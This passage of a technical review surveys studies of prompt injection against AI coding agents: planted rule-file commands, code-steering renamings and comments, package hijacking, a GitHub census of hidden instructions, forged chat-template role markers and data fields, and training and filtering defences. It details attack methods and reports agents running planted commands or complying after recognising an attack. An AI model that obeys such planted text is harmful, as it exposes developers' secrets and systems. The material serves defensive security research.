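(The paper also gives 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini.) Each model ran fewer of the planted commands in Copilot than in Cursor, and Gemini was the more vulnerable model in only one of the two editors. An attack success rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to a product's vulnerability unless the model was tested in that product.

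An attack counted as successful even if the command that ran only partly matched the planted one. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the automatic verdict was right 99.1% of the time and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. Instructions to explore the system, for example by listing its settings, would do little damage alone and succeeded 91% of the time, while the nine instructions to send data out succeeded 56% of the time.

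The editors were set to run commands without the developer's approval, which helped the attacker because a developer might have stopped some of them. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version of the attack in which the assistant had to write the command into one of the project's programs. In 88% of 314 tests, the program contained the malicious code, which would run whenever the developer ran the program.

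Planted instructions succeeded far more often when they were worded as compulsory. In a smaller test of 20 instructions, 15 succeeded in their original form, but at most one did without the compulsory wording. The 84% figure therefore applies to instructions with effective framing, though the researchers did not try to disguise them further.

### Suggestions that lean towards insecure code

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues showed in *XOXO* (2025) that an attacker can steer inline completion without planting any instructions. Their attacker can commit changes to a shared project and renames variables in it. The renaming doesn't change how the program works, so a reviewer would have little reason to object.

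In their demonstration, they removed one word from the name of a setting in a web application. Copilot had been suggesting a safe database search, but after the change it consistently suggested one open to SQL injection across several sessions. GitHub has since fixed this case.

To find harmful renamings automatically, the researchers used the model's confidence in its own output, which they defined as the average log probability of the tokens:

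$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\ln P_1 + \ln P_2 + \dots + \ln P_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the completion, and $P_1$ to $P_n$ are the probabilities the model gave them. The search tries single renamings first. If none of them makes the completion go wrong, it combines them, starting with those that lowered this average the most. This works because two changes that each lower the model's confidence usually lower it more when combined.

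Across eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search produced buggy code in 84% of cases on average and insecure code in 52%. The tests used simulated prompts, each containing three solved problems from the same collection and an instruction to follow their style. A real assistant may give the surrounding code less weight. The attacker also has to guess which feature the developer will write next, and needs access to the same model to search for a renaming that works.

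*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024) describes INSEC, an attack that inserts one short comment on the line above the cursor in every request. A random search finds the comment by changing tokens and keeping the versions that produce the most insecure code. The researchers tested the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Copilot and several open models, covering 16 kinds of weakness in five programming languages. The share of insecure completions rose by about 50 percentage points, while most of the tools wrote working code nearly as often as before. Developing an attack on the GPT model cost less than $10.

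A comment in a shared file would be much less effective, because it would rarely be just above the cursor. Jenko and colleagues inserted their comment through a malicious editor plug-in that altered Copilot's requests. Someone who can install such a plug-in can already run commands on the developer's machine, although insecure suggestions may be harder to notice than those commands. INSEC is therefore good evidence that a comment can steer completions, but weak evidence that an outsider could do it by contributing to a project.

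### A package of the attacker's choosing

Models sometimes invent the name of a software package, and an attacker who registers that name can supply malicious code to anyone who installs it. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a package first, then plants text in a rule file so that agents use it in place of a well-known one. This attack doesn't depend on a model inventing the package's name by chance.

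The researchers made harmless imitations of ten Python packages and put them on a private copy of the public package index. They measured how often the agent's code imported the imitation, and how often the code also ran and used it. The main test used five open models in OpenHands, an open-source agent. A separate model repeatedly rewrote the planted text after trials on a simulated agent. With this text, the agent's code imported the imitation in 79% of tasks on average and ran and used it in 68%, compared with 15% and 11% for a conventional hand-written injection.

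Text that the researchers had optimised on OpenHands also worked on commercial agents. Cursor imported the imitation in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did so in 31% to 59%. These tasks involved writing a new program. When agents had to refactor several files in an existing project, the rate was 19% across 43 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planted text has less influence when it makes up a smaller part of the prompt. Much everyday work with agents is more like the refactoring tasks than writing a new program.

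The attack succeeded in 27 of Claude Code's 87 tasks involving NumPy, a package for numerical work, and chance seems to have prevented many more successes. In 33 other tasks, the agent wrote code that imported the imitation package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to the real one. Many of those attempts might have succeeded in a project that installs missing packages automatically. The agent recognised the attack and refused in only 16 tasks. In three more, it recognised the attack but complied anyway, apparently because the text was in a rule file.

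Among models run in the same agent program, the more capable ones were more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those models following rule files more faithfully, which is normally what a developer wants. Injection detectors also performed poorly on rule files. Of the five tested, the one that missed the fewest malicious files (20%) also flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

### What the developer asks for

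Developers also affect the risk through the tasks they assign. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 open-source projects. They planted a script that sent a secret to a server, either in a file the agent would need for its task or in another file that the first one called. Unlike the text in a poisoned rule file, this was ordinary malicious code that worked if the agent ran it.

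The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the developer asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% when asked to set up the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. The highest rate is about five times the lowest, although the difference is given as 4.5-fold in the paper. A person who ran the tests in a poisoned project would run the script too, so part of the risk comes from the task itself.

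But agents that had read the poisoned file also warned the developer less often when running tests (11% of runs) than during setup (36%). Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. Running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5, with another agent called OpenCode, and with Claude Code, which was the most resistant of the four combinations.

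The wording of the request had a smaller effect. The researchers rewrote each task in three styles drawn from real prompts on social media. Very short, vague requests lowered the success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%. Requests full of typos raised it to 26.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers chose these three styles from 15 because they stood out in a preliminary test, so wording in general probably has an even smaller effect.

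The paper gives two conflicting explanations for the benefit of short requests. The one that fits the data better is that the agent does less and stops before running the malicious file. In one matched pair of runs, the short request led to two test commands instead of six. The other explanation is that a vague request makes the agent explore more and find the malicious file, but agents with short requests read the file about as often as the others and raised slightly fewer warnings. A developer would gain little by writing vaguer prompts, since an agent that tests less is also less useful.

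Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run.

In AIShellJack, the developer's request made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each of five requests, including one to rewrite the README. This is compatible with the later study's result because Cursor read the rule file whatever the task was, while the scripts in the later study ran only if the task led the agent to them.

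Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, isolated the effect of position by giving agents exactly the same malicious text in three places. The attack success rates were:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from a running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message caused by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

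An agent trying to get past an error has a reason to follow advice about fixing it. To exploit this, an attacker must control a live service that the developer's program uses, which is harder than filing an issue. Still, the experiment helps explain why success rates vary so much across studies. Text in a rule file or an error message appears where the agent looks for guidance, while the same text in an ordinary file usually fails.

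### What people have planted on GitHub

All these researchers planted the text themselves, but Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for text that other people had planted. They collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed change) created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. An archive supplied roughly 48 million more, including comments, going back to August 2025.

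The researchers searched for HTML comments rather than suspicious phrases. In an earlier trial, 116 of 123 phrase matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. After the researchers removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million of the 143 million items still contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, and 60% of those were text that GitHub had copied from a project's own forms. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for an AI.

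| Purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 |

Only 43 were attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. The same number asked an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. To help maintainers spot automated contributors, some projects hid a request for them to add robot emojis to the title. Even a strong language model had trouble telling attacks from legitimate uses. It labelled 1,019 of the items in the final review as attacks, but the researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels.

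The attackers chose their targets with some care. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed an agent that the project ran, usually one that sorted issues, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields. Nineteen were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Eleven were copies of one issue that a single account posted in its own projects to make visiting agents star and follow them.

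Nineteen of the attacks were meant to steal passwords or other secrets through an unwanted command. Eight were meant to produce a wrong verdict, in one case with a forged note claiming that somebody had already reviewed the issue. The other 16 were meant to use the agent for a private purpose. For example, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player's request for a new command contained a hidden instruction to make the command award that player a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review.

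Planted text also tends to stay in place. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one targeted project had removed the text.

READMEs were cleaner. Of the two million most popular GitHub projects, 107 had hidden text for AI in their README, and in four of them the text was an attack. A project's own maintainers usually write its README, and they have little reason to attack their users.

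### Whether the attacks would have worked

Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models in simulated versions of the agents that the attackers had targeted. The models could request commands, but the simulation did not execute them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied at least partly with eight attacks (19%): four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Projects that run an agent on every new issue have a financial reason to choose a model like Luna. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model performed any of the attackers' actions.

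In some tests, the models resisted the planted instructions but also left the legitimate task undone. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 tests, and Sonnet returned none in 16. An outsider who can't take over an agent might still stop it from working on an issue.

Each attack was tried only once on each model. Even if the 43 attacks were a random sample, a model that resisted all of them could still fail up to about 8% of the time. The attacks were also a weaker test than an attacker could devise because, unlike Wang and colleagues, the attackers probably hadn't optimised their text against the models being tested.

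AI developers also run such tests. According to Maloyan and Namiot, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 reported that the model blocked 88% of injections in an internal test. That model dates from early 2025, so the replay is better evidence about recent models. But neither result covers poisoned rule files, which Sonnet 4.6 often followed in the package study.

### How attacks can be both effective and rare

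AIShellJack's 84% and the census's one in 3.3 million are answers to different questions. The expected number of successful attacks is

$$N \times p \times r \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $p$ is the share that contain an attack, $r$ is the chance that a suitable agent reads one of those, and $s$ is the chance that the agent then complies. Laboratory studies measure $s$, with an attack in every test and an agent that is certain to read it. The census measures $p$. If agents had read all 43 attacks and complied as often as Luna did, about eight would have succeeded. At AIShellJack's highest rate, the number would have been 36. Both are tiny fractions of 143 million, but a single success in a widely used project could expose the secrets that protect its releases.

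Projects also differed widely from the average. Most had no attacks, while Google's Gemini CLI, a popular coding agent whose project uses AI to sort its issues, had four. Attacks could quickly become common because filing an issue takes almost no effort. The monthly count showed no clear trend between June and September, but with so few attacks, only a large change would have been visible.

The census count is also a lower bound. The census left out private projects, instructions in plain view, and anything planted in source code, commit messages or rule files. Its only source of comments was the archive, which by August 2026 held about 2% as many issues as the full collection. The language models that screened the items may also have missed some attacks.

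The gap is most serious for rule files and similar material, because agents follow them so readily. Skills are shared packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Liu and colleagues' 2026 overview cites a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. That figure covers flaws of every kind, so it isn't a rate of attacks and can't be compared with the one from GitHub. Among the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

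## Forged role markers and data fields that pass as instructions

A planted instruction usually reaches a coding agent inside a tool result, which typically has the lowest priority of the roles in a chat template. An attacker can try to raise the instruction's priority by forging role markers, so that part of the tool result looks like a separate message from the user or the system. For example, a stranger's comment on a bug report about `parse_date` could imitate the marker that ends a tool result, then the marker that begins a system message, and then give an instruction to put "heron" in every commit message. GitHub would store this as one comment, but the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and might treat the last part as an instruction from the company that runs the agent.

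Researchers have studied forged markers mostly on open-weight models, but they have also tested forged data fields on deployed coding agents.

### Imitating the chat template

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared plain planted instructions with the same instructions inside imitations of each model's own role markers. It used two sets of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, agents carry out multi-step jobs in areas such as banking and travel, while InjecAgent tests how an agent responds to a single poisoned tool result. Across six open-weight models, plain instructions succeeded about 5% of the time on AgentDojo and 15% on InjecAgent, while forged markers raised those averages to about 32% and 46%.

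The increase on AgentDojo ranged from 13 percentage points for Grok-2 to 51 for gpt-oss-120b. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 was less affected because its template separates speakers only weakly, so a forged marker carries little authority.

Forged markers also let an attacker invent a whole conversation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to the attacker's request. On InjecAgent, these dialogues succeeded 52% of the time with forged markers but only 8% with plain role labels, a lower rate than for a single plain instruction. On AgentDojo, the rates were 39% and 20%, so the conversation was persuasive there even without the markers.

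An attacker doesn't need to know a model's exact template, because imitations of one model's template also worked on other models, especially those with similar templates, and on closed models such as GPT-4o. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for effective imitations and reached an average success rate of 79.76% on AgentDojo across seven closed-source agents. They also examined 942 commercial agents, and vendors confirmed more than 70 vulnerabilities to forged structure, although this count includes products other than coding tools.

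### One reserved token or several ordinary ones

A forged marker could work because the model recognises its characters, or because the tokenizer converts them into the same reserved token that marks real boundaries. A tokenizer can turn one twelve-character marker in Qwen3's template into either a single reserved token or six subwords, which are ordinary tokens for pieces of text. Both decode to the same characters, so a log of the prompt looks the same either way. Whoever runs the tokenizer decides which version the model receives. By default, vLLM produces the reserved token even when the characters come from a tool result.

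In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) used this choice to separate the two explanations. They tested four open-weight models on 400 poisoned tool results for each of two attacks, one to trigger a harmful tool call and one to steal the user's data. They kept the text the same and changed only the tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool.

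Splitting the markers into subwords also adds 7 to 33 tokens to the prompt, which could affect the model for unrelated reasons. As a control, the researchers kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt had the same number of tokens. They then calculated what they call the identity gap:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{reserved tokens, equal token count}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{subwords})$$

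The two prompts have the same text and length, so the gap measures how much the attack gains from reserved tokens. The extra tokens alone changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points. The table gives the success rates for the harmful-tool attack, and its last column gives the gap for data theft.

| Model | Reserved tokens | Reserved tokens, equal count | Subwords | Plain role labels | Gap | Gap for data theft |
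|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 40% | 52% | 58 | 50 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 71% | 11% | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 85% | 26% | 31% | 59 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 83% | 75% | 20% | 8 | under 1 |

The gap was between 39 and 66 points on three of the four model families, even though no characters had changed. On Llama, a forged marker split into subwords did worse than the role's name written out.

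Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, where reserved markers appear only at real boundaries between messages, so the model can learn to treat them as a sign that a new instruction is coming. To test this, they replaced each forged marker's input vector, the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. The attack stayed at or near full strength on both models they tried when they used the vector of a different reserved token, but it succeeded only 58% of the time on Llama when they used the average of the marker's subword vectors. They also compared three models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and found that it strengthened the preference for reserved markers in all three.

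Qwen3-8B relies more on the characters. Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points. When the researchers turned off the model's reasoning, the gap rose from 8 points to 50, because the subword version's success rate fell from 75% to 36%. Qwen apparently uses its reasoning to infer from the characters that a new message has begun, which helps the attacker. The 8-point gap also depends on the forged text. Two other forged messages gave gaps of about 0 and 19 points on Qwen and 55 and 62 points on Llama.

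Deng and colleagues had earlier split the markers on Qwen3-8B and concluded that reserved tokens made no difference, because the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that tiny change but found that the same split lowered the attack success rate by 54 percentage points. In their reproduction, they measured the probability after the model had already begun a tool call, so the figure left out cases where it would never have made one.

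Reserved tokens also helped the attacker on complete AgentDojo tasks, by 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for the larger Qwen3-32B. None of these experiments used a coding tool.

### A tokenizer setting that helps

People who run open-weight models themselves can use a setting in Hugging Face's tokenizers that splits special tokens into subwords, but it applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary added tokens, which the setting leaves whole. This matters for coding agents because they read much of a project through tools.

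Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which had 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 models, the setting missed at least one marker used for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. Reserved tokens still raised the success rate of attacks that used only the missed markers by 9 to 20 points on the four models tested, but these attacks succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message. The setting misses no tool markers in Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss.

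A more complete fix is to tokenize untrusted text separately, with a tokenizer that never produces reserved tokens. The researchers' version didn't change any tokens in 545 normal AgentDojo tool outputs, so it should rarely interfere with ordinary work. The fix requires software that tracks which text is untrusted. It also changes how the model receives text that quotes the markers legitimately, such as documentation about chat templates.

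Neither fix stops an attacker who looks for a substitute marker. Zhan and colleagues tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings on each model, picked the one that worked best on one set of cases, and tested it on another.

| Model | No defence | Markers split, best of six simple respellings | Markers split, best spelling found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 53% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 26% | 70% |
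| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 75% | 81% |

On every model except Qwen, the best spelling replaced the markers with ordinary tokens that had similar input vectors. These tokens needn't look like role markers, so a filter that checks for suspicious characters could miss them. Anyone can find such tokens for an open-weight model because its vectors are public. The setting is still worth turning on because it weakens attacks that copy the published template.

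Developers who use a commercial assistant usually can't choose its tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues didn't study hosted services, some of which reject text that contains reserved markers, so their percentages don't apply to those products.

### Why web escaping stops only some markers

Applications often build a prompt by inserting outside text into a template. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, uses Handlebars as its default prompt format. Handlebars is a templating language widely used for web pages, and it normally escapes inserted text by replacing characters that have a special meaning in web pages with harmless codes. A developer might reasonably expect this escaping to disable forged role markers too.

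Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, found that escaping disables only some forged role markers. It rewrites angle brackets and quotation marks, but not square brackets, colons or the hash signs that begin a Markdown heading. Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four commercial models through their APIs. In half of the attacks, the planted text told the model to abandon its task and print a code word. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini did so for five styles of marker.

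| Style of forged marker | Markers that survive escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | none | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | one third | 33% | 0% |
| Role name and colon | all | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown heading | all | about 88% | about 88% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the markers. Even then, the XML attack usually worked, perhaps because the instruction itself was still readable.

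The choice of model mattered far more than escaping. Across all styles, escaping lowered the success rate from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack with or without escaping. The tests used small simulated applications, including some for code review, rather than deployed coding assistants.

Escaping also works poorly for code because it replaces characters that programs need. If a tool escaped `if day < 1`, the model would receive `if day &lt; 1`.

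### Data fields treated as commands

A model may also act on ordinary data that has no role marker. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) asked three commercial models to write Python to process a JSON file. One field contained a system command, and the field's name suggested that the command should run at startup. In 99 of 100 trials, GPT-4o wrote code that would run the command. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in all 100.

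Real configuration files often contain commands for software to run, so a developer might have wanted this code. The result is worrying mainly because no model refused over the risk of running a command from a data file.

In another of Schwarz's tests, a C++ file contained an instruction to multiply two numbers in a disabled section that the compiler would skip. All three models identified the section when analysing the file. DeepSeek followed the instruction in 53 of 100 trials and Gemini in 28, while GPT-4o never did.

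In the other test, the prompt had a short technical header and a request for a one-line greeting, encoded only as a block of numbers. DeepSeek wrote the greeting program 75 times out of 100, Gemini 44 times and GPT-4o twice. The models had no tools and nobody ran their code, so the tests show how models interpret data, not how often a deployed assistant would do damage.

### Forged records in tool results

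An attacker can misdirect an agent without planting an instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows the user's intended steps but sends a bank transfer to an account the attacker chose. An attacker could just as easily mislead a coding agent about who wrote a comment or whether it has already reviewed some code.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks of this kind. A tool result often combines trusted fields, such as the author's name that GitHub attaches to a comment, with untrusted ones, such as the comment's text. The attacker writes text in an untrusted field that imitates the surrounding format, so that the model mistakes part of it for trusted data. If $I$ is the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, a successful attack means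 that

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

where $\Vert$ means that one piece of text contains the other. The model responds almost as if the attacker's text were in the trusted data. In an ordinary prompt injection, it would respond as if that text were part of $I$.

The researchers demonstrated two such attacks on the deployed coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asked the agent to apply a fix that a project maintainer had recommended on GitHub. A stranger's comment contained text that looked like a second comment, with a maintainer's name and a command. All three agents could be made to run the command.

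In the other case, the developer asked the agent to review a proposed change and merge it if it was safe. The change's description contained a forged record of the agent fetching some harmless code. The agent treated the harmless code as the code under review and merged the real, malicious change without reading it.

By default, all three agents asked for approval before running a command. But their explanations repeated the false information, so Choi and colleagues expect that many developers would have approved the commands. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible in real products, but the paper gives no success rate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

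The researchers measured how often models make this mistake by asking six of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, simple questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. When the results were in JSON, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases. Tools normally escape quotation marks inside a JSON field so that other software knows where the field ends. This works for conventional parsers, which follow exact rules, but it often failed to protect the models. Even imitations that no parser would accept as JSON structure fooled GPT-5.2 in 36% to 43% of cases.

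Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2 as an agent on AgentDojo. Attacks using forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary planted instructions. One reason is that the agent is still doing what the user asked, only with false information. The planted instructions also came from an existing benchmark that model developers may have trained against, so the newness of forged data may explain part of the difference.

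Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields reduced the attacks' success rate on the JSON questions to at most 3%. But it lowered the models' accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need some of those characters. Accuracy would probably fall even further with source code.

Adding an unpredictable suffix to every field name worked better. It also reduced the attack success rate to at most 3% on the JSON questions, usually with little loss of accuracy. But the method needs named fields, so it can't protect plain text or Markdown. On AgentDojo, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded, mostly by adding a false entry to a list the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake payment in a list to be totalled. A coding agent counting how many people had reported a bug in `parse_date` could include a fake report in the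 same way.

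## Training and filters that look past the format

A tokenizer setting can weaken forged role markers, but it doesn't stop a harmful request in valid code or an instruction in an ordinary comment. Stopping those requires judging what the text asks for, whatever its format. Developers can train the model to do this, or add a filter that blocks or cleans risky text. Either defence can perform very well against a fixed set of attacks but fail against an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack to suit the defence. Either can also interfere with ordinary programming, where comments often specify what the code should do.

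### Retraining small models against CodeMimicry

Liang and colleagues tested five kinds of training against their own attack, CodeMimicry, on two small open models.

| Training | Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on attack examples | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 62% |
| Representation Bending | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 38% |
| Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B | 90% | 8% |
| SafeChain (safer reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 92% | 94% |
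| SafePath (early intervention in reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-8B | 92% | 42% |

Fine-tuning was the most direct approach. The researchers generated ten attack programs for each of 50 AdvBench requests and trained the model on these 500 programs and 100 harmless ones. Attacks built from 50 other requests still succeeded 62% of the time, so the training generalized only partly.

Circuit Breakers and Representation Bending train a model's internal activations as well as its replies. After this training, attack programs that used to succeed produced activations closer to those of refused programs. Circuit Breakers may have done best because it reacts to harmful content as the model forms it, so the request's format matters less. Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen the signs of harm in the prompt itself, but this barely helped against CodeAttack.

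The 8% figure may not hold against other attacks. CodeMimicry revises its programs after a failure, but nobody redesigned it to defeat Circuit Breakers. In the study by Shuoming Zhang and colleagues, a harmful schema combined with an automated jailbreak usually got past Circuit Breakers. Liang and colleagues didn't report whether any of the five methods made the models worse at programming or more likely to refuse harmless code.

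### Teaching a safe answer in code

Most safety training teaches models to refuse in prose, which a model can't do when a grammar restricts its output to Python. In June 2026, Yitong Zhang and colleagues proposed CodeShield, which trains a model to respond instead with "honeypot code", harmless code unrelated to the request. For example, a model asked for malware might write a Python function that sorts a list.

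For each malicious request, the training data rank three kinds of answer:

$$y_{\text{refusal}} \succ y_{\text{honeypot}} \succ y_{\text{harmful}}$$

The model learns this ranking from pairs through direct preference optimization, a common training method that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(p,y^+) - s(p,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad s(p,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

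Here $y^+$ is the better answer to prompt $p$ and $y^-$ is the worse one. $P_\theta$ is the model being trained, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more strongly than the frozen copy does.

The lower half of the ranking matters because a grammar that removes the refusal leaves only harmful and harmless code, in their original proportions. Suppose a model refuses a request in prose with probability 99%, writes harmful code with probability 0.8% and writes harmless code with probability 0.2%. Under the grammar, the probability of harmful code would be 80%. If training changed the original probabilities of harmful and harmless code to 0.05% and 0.95%, it would be 5%.

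The researchers paired each of 2,000 malicious requests with five random pieces of honeypot code. They added 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the models' skills. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers under a Python grammar, averaged over two sets of malicious requests, and the share of short programming problems it solved on its first try.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, trained to refuse in prose | Harmful, CodeShield | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, CodeShield |
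|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83% | 77% | 6% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 46% | 6% | 49% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 47% | 8% | 54% | 47% |

Llama's seven-point loss would matter in a coding tool, but the honeypot code probably didn't cause it, since training Llama only to refuse in prose led to a loss of nearly nine points. The programming problems were also too ordinary to show whether a penetration tester would get honeypot code for a legitimate request. Such a false refusal would be confusing, because the tester would receive working but irrelevant code with no explanation.

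Variety in the honeypot code is meant to prevent the failure seen in GPT-5, which often wrote only `pass` until a stricter grammar ruled that out. In an adaptive test, another model rewrote the grammar up to ten times to exclude whatever harmless code the target had produced. The rate of harmful answers stayed between 4% and 13%. But the researchers counted only the answer from the last round, while a real attacker could keep the most harmful answer from any round. They also left the requests undisguised, and CodeShield might do much worse on a request that the model doesn't recognise as malicious.

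### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Models become vulnerable to planted instructions partly because developers train them to follow instructions. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with the versions released before that training. The effect varied widely. The share of planted instructions obeyed rose from 2.4% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 50% to 57% for InternVL3.5-38B.

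Developers need to teach models whose instructions to follow. In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains a model on conflicts between roles in the chat template and rewards it for obeying the higher-priority role. If a system message forbids changes to the tests and a tool result contains an instruction to change them, the model should leave them unchanged.

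StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), separates the developer's instruction from outside data more strictly. It puts them in different parts of a fixed format, keeps the data from imitating the markers that separate them, and trains the model on data containing instructions it should ignore. SecAlign, its successor from the same year, uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, as CodeShield does. For the date parser, the better answer would fix `parse_date`, and the worse one would obey a planted comment and put "heron" in the commit message.

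This training suits a task such as summarising an email, where the model should never follow instructions in the data. A coding agent has to follow some guidance from the project, including rule files, installation steps and error messages. An attacker can poison that guidance, as Wang and colleagues did with rule files. Forged data is also a problem because it may contain no instruction for the model to ignore. It fooled GPT-5.2 about half the time on AgentDojo.

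Commercial developers rarely publish enough to isolate the effect of this training, but attacks on finished models give some idea of how well it works. Jie Zhang and colleagues first tried seven fixed attack templates on AgentDojo. They then pooled adaptive attacks from three sources: a model that learned short additions to a template, an agent that rewrote whole templates, and seven human experts who worked 144 hours in total. They tried every attack in the pool on every model and counted a task as compromised if any attack succeeded.

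| Model | Fixed templates | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90% | 100% |

Haiku looked about as safe as GPT-5.5 against the fixed templates, but the adaptive attacks compromised nearly all of its tasks. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the adaptive tests covered only banking tasks. Haiku's instructions also told it to act without asking for clarification. With its default instructions, it had often put off vague financial requests, and the attacks had failed. Developers who want a coding agent to work unattended may give it similar instructions.

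Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Many had done well against fixed attacks, but strong adaptive attackers could get past almost all of them, including defences that retrain the model.

### Security rules in the system prompt

A company that builds on a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but can put security rules in the system prompt. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated such rules from known attacks and tested them on RedCode with six models. The rules reduced the share of harmful operations that agents carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. A separate guard model, Llama Guard 3, gave almost the same result (42.7%). The rules worked better against requests for malware, lowering the average severity score from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10.

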